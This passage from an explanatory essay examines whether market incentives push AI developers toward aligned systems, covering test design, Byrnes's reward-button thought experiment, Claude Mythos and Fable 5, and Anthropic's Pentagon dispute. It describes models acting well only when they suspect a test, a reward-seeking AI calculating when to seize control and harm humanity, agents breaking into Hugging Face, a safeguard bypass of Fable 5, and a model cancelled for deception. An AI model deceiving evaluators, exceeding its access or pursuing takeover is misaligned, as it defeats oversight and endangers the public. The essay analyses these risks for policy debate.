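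Commercial pressure doesn't necessarily favour the worse repair. At Anthropic, training on the advice conversations took about one twenty-eighth as much text as training on the test-like scenarios, so the better method was also more economical. But someone had to discover the better method first. A customer who looked only at the blackmail test would have seen a blackmail rate of about 1 per cent for either model and had no reason to pay more for the better one. The audit revealed the difference, and Anthropic had to care enough about the answer to run it.

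Public alarm can make it harder to check whether a repair works beyond the examples used in training. Suppose a developer knows of 20 situations in which its model misbehaves, trains the model on 15 and keeps five back as a test. If the model improves on those five as well, the repair has probably gone beyond the examples. If a newspaper then reports one of the five and customers demand an immediate fix, the quickest response is to train on that situation too, which leaves four for testing. After a few more scandals, the model would behave perfectly in every situation anyone had complained about, but the developer would have no independent way to tell whether the repairs extended to other situations. The developer can write new tests, but it has to keep making them realistic enough that newer models don't recognise them as tests.

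None of this would be enough for a model like the one Byrnes describes, which would also behave well in the held-back situations if it suspected a test. Developers would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. They can examine how they trained it, or look at its internal activity, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with Claude. The need for such evidence is growing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises detecting misalignment that a model never puts into words.

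## Can a frightening system still make money?

Even if developers had tests that exposed every misaligned model, companies might keep using some of the models that failed. Gooen expects buyers to reject such systems, but Byrnes's second objection is that an openly misaligned AI could earn its owner a lot of money until it became powerful enough to take over.

### An AI that works for a button

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines an AI that is rewarded when someone presses a physical button on a wall. After watching its owner press the button a few times, the AI wants more presses, much as an addict wants a drug. It doesn't care about its owner's interests, the law or anyone's welfare. A few presses would be enough because Byrnes is thinking of future systems that learn more like a human brain does. AlphaZero, by contrast, needed millions of rewards to get good at Go.

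The owner gives this AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from the same bank account. After withdrawing the money, they will wait a year before pressing the button and use that time to look for law-breaking or other "funny business". The owner alone decides what counts, so the AI has good reason to ask first when it is unsure.

If the AI believes the promise and has no other way to get the button pressed, it will try hard to make the money honestly. The owner doesn't need to understand its business decisions, because competent lawyers and accountants can check them, and the police and the public have a year to notice anything those checks miss. The owner can therefore profit from an AI they know is misaligned.

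The arrangement fails once the AI has an easier way to get the button pressed. It might manipulate or threaten its owner, steal the button, or send copies of itself across the internet to gather power. Byrnes admits that an AI able to make $1 billion by itself could probably do some of this already, so building a successful app may be a more realistic task. A powerful enough AI would seize the button and probably want to wipe out most or all of humanity to stop people from interfering with it.

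The AI could attempt a takeover early, while its chance of success is still small. Suppose honest work gives it a 90 per cent chance of one button press, while control of the button would give it 1,000 presses. If it values every press equally and gets nothing when a takeover fails, it will attempt one as soon as its chance of success exceeds 0.09 per cent. The owner could not foresee the attempt from the AI's excellent business record.

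The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a partial remedy in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Byrnes quotes. The owner would reward the AI with secret codes instead of pressing a button, and the first code would give it 99 per cent of the satisfaction it could ever get. Suppose the AI has at least a 99 per cent chance of receiving that code if it cooperates and at most a 98 per cent chance if it rebels. Cooperation is then worth at least 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801 of the maximum, while rebellion is worth at most 0.98. But developers can't simply install such precise preferences in a modern AI, and Byrnes thinks the codes would be only slightly better than the button.

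A commenter doubted that the AI would keep wanting the button, since human addicts often wish they could stop wanting their drug. Byrnes replied that people wish this because they have other desires, which a developer could switch off in an AI beforehand. Byrnes still calls the plan terrible, and describes it because other people will be tempted to try something like it.

The example assumes that no rival sells an aligned AI that is equally capable, and Gooen could fairly answer that nobody would choose this one if a rival did. But the example still shows that misalignment alone needn't make a system unprofitable, even when everybody knows about it. The owner would also keep the whole $1 billion while sharing the risk of a takeover with everyone else.

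### Systems built without customers

Byrnes's third objection is that somebody may build an alarming system even if it can't make money. Google DeepMind built MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, although there was no obvious market for a superhuman player of board games. People enjoy doing science and making impressive demonstrations.

Gooen would probably reply that a game-playing program is cheap compared with an AI that can run companies, and that anyone who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model needs paying customers. Byrnes anticipates this reply. His objection matters most to people who, like him, think superintelligence will need new ideas more than expensive hardware. If they are right, a small group of researchers could build it without asking what customers want.

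The objection still has some merit even if Gooen is right about the cost. Investors pay for a model long before customers see it, and DeepMind had funding from Google. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer could reject them. Expensive systems may eventually need buyers, but a sufficiently dangerous one could cause harm before then.

### Why people might use a system they know is dangerous

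AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, explains why even people who care about humanity might sell or use an AI that they believed could cause human extinction.

In one example, a client can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that such AIs have bad motives and that humanity is gradually losing power as resources pass to them. But hiring one AI lawyer adds very little to this problem and saves the client $9,900.

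In another case, somebody must decide whether to release the largest model so far, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is the one that threatens humanity. If they value humanity's future ten times as much as their own career, that risk matters to them as much as losing a tenth of their career. They will therefore release the model if cancelling the release would damage their career more than that.

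Developers are more tempted to release a risky model if they expect somebody else to release a similar one anyway, because holding back would then achieve little. Daniela Amodei made a similar point when she explained why Anthropic would eventually have to release a model like Mythos. The temptation also grows if the harm is decades away, since people usually care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now.

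This argument about incentives doesn't show how often people would act on them. A law against AI lawyers would also remove the client's choice. Still, the argument reveals a weakness in Gooen's view, which is that buyers have good reason to avoid a system that endangers them personally but much less reason to avoid one that adds slightly to a danger everybody shares.

### Claude Mythos goes on sale

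Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 was a real test of whether alarming abilities sell. A few days earlier, people had found descriptions of the model online after an error in the company's publishing system. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

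This skill can help a company repair its software or a criminal break into it. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos first to nearly 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, in a programme called Project Glasswing. By early June it had invited about 150 more, among them hospitals and suppliers of power and water. Applicants had to pass Anthropic's security checks.

Anthropic still planned to charge for Mythos. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* reports that Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use, after which partners would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Partners who expected attackers to get a similar model had good reason to pay, because they would want to find the flaws in their own software first.

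On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a new version for trusted partners, but had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's screening models, called classifiers, blocked requests that might help an attacker, along with many harmless ones that looked similar. Three days later, the company described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

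That number measures how many people could use Fable 5, and some of them had it through a subscription they already paid for, which makes it hard to tell how much revenue the model brought in. But in July Anthropic planned to start charging most subscribers extra for it, so the company evidently expected people to pay.

The release offers some evidence for each side. People bought the model for the same ability that frightened others, which counts against Gooen's correlation. But Anthropic made the model tamer before selling it widely, as Gooen would expect. Customers did not ask for all of these changes. Many complained that the safeguards blocked too much, and Anthropic admitted that keeping their data for 30 days to catch misuse had "real costs for us with customers".

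### Eighteen days under export controls

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government sent Anthropic an order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

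Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and the fullest account comes from the company. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

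The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government decisions, records the same dates for the start and end of the order. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the reversal.

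The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to security commitments by Anthropic. The company had agreed to give officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report serious ways around those safeguards quickly, and supply computing power for government research.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts more harmless coding work. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the classifier made the product slightly worse and removed almost no hazard, but got rid of the demonstration that had alarmed officials. This is very close to what Trim predicted.

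Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. It says the government's testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this too is Anthropic's account. The scare may also have produced some real safety, because officials with early access to later models could find hazards Anthropic has missed. The scare also shows that looking dangerous can be expensive. Anthropic lost the use of its best product for nearly three weeks, although the evidence it has published suggests that cheaper models could do the same thing.

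### Do developers advertise through fear?

Some critics think developers frighten people on purpose, a charge at least as old as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI said the full model was too dangerous to release, then published larger and larger versions until November. Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, was OpenAI's vice-president of research at the time. Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic was using the same marketing methods for Mythos, since scarcity helps to justify a high price.

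When the government restricted Fable 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a month earlier, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture suspect a different motive.

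People can reasonably suspect a commercial motive behind warnings that a model is dangerous. A warning that a model can out-hack nearly everyone also advertises its ability, and newspapers repeat the claim for free. The warning may even create customers, since banks alarmed by it need better defences and Anthropic sells them.

There is good evidence that Mythos was more than a frightening story. Companies with their own security experts agreed to try it, although JPMorganChase promised only to take a "rigorous, independent approach" to deciding how to proceed. A federal court's summary of the record cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. GPT-2's uneventful release suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the danger, but it could have done so honestly.

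Fear also cost Anthropic money, even if customers' fear of hackers was good for business. The company delayed the general release, doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards, and then lost the model altogether for a time. Once the government became alarmed, which was clearly bad for business, Anthropic worked hard to persuade everybody that Fable 5 was no more dangerous than models already on sale.

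Whether a frightening system can make money depends on what people fear about it. A developer can profit from the fear that a powerful model will fall into the wrong hands, because customers then want the model for themselves. It is much harder to profit from the fear that a model will deceive its own users. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too deceptive, it gave customers no reason to want it, so advertising is a poor explanation for that warning, though it may explain the tone of some others.

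### The Pentagon punishes a supplier for its limits

The US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, caused Anthropic more trouble in 2026 than any other customer. It objected to limits on how it could use Claude, rather than to Claude being frightening.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed much that its ordinary terms forbade, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department nevertheless gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

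That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI would make possible.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it didn't. Congress created that label to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

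Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed a formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning, one of Hegseth's under secretaries was still negotiating with Amodei by email and wrote that they were "very close".

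The under secretary, Emil Michael, feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its two limits only if the department called for permission at the time. Thayer (2026) defends the department's position for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

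Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model running on the department's systems. The two limits were contractual promises that the company had no technical means of enforcing. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and was relying instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

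Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

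Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the appeals court in Washington DC sided with the department and refused to suspend the other designation while reviewing it. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable AI models are, and one called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

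On 25 September those two judges upheld the designation, and the third dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile the department is allowed to keep Claude out of its own supply chain, although the California court has rejected the much wider ban.

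### What each customer was afraid of

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the company's annualised revenue in February. The threat to its other business was far more serious. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, though a company suing for relief has reason to overstate its losses.

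More than 100 business customers had already contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These customers seem to have feared the government more than they feared Claude. The court's evidence doesn't cover private users, so it can't show whether the refusal also won the company any customers.

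The dispute complicates Gooen's argument that customers prefer systems they can steer. A general may well find a model easier to steer if its maker has no say in how he uses it. But the people most at risk from mass surveillance or a mistaken strike are outside the Pentagon and its suppliers, and the customer's wish for control worked against a safeguard for them. The Pentagon is an unusual customer, since an ordinary business that disliked Anthropic's terms could only go elsewhere.

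It is less clear what the Pentagon was punishing. Judge Lin concluded that it was Anthropic's public criticism, and that the department might have quietly made a deal after making an example of the company. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the Washington judges said the refusal itself prompted the designation. Either way, Anthropic suffered after warning a customer that its product wasn't reliable enough for a particular use. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Other developers may now be slower to tell the government what their models can't safely do.
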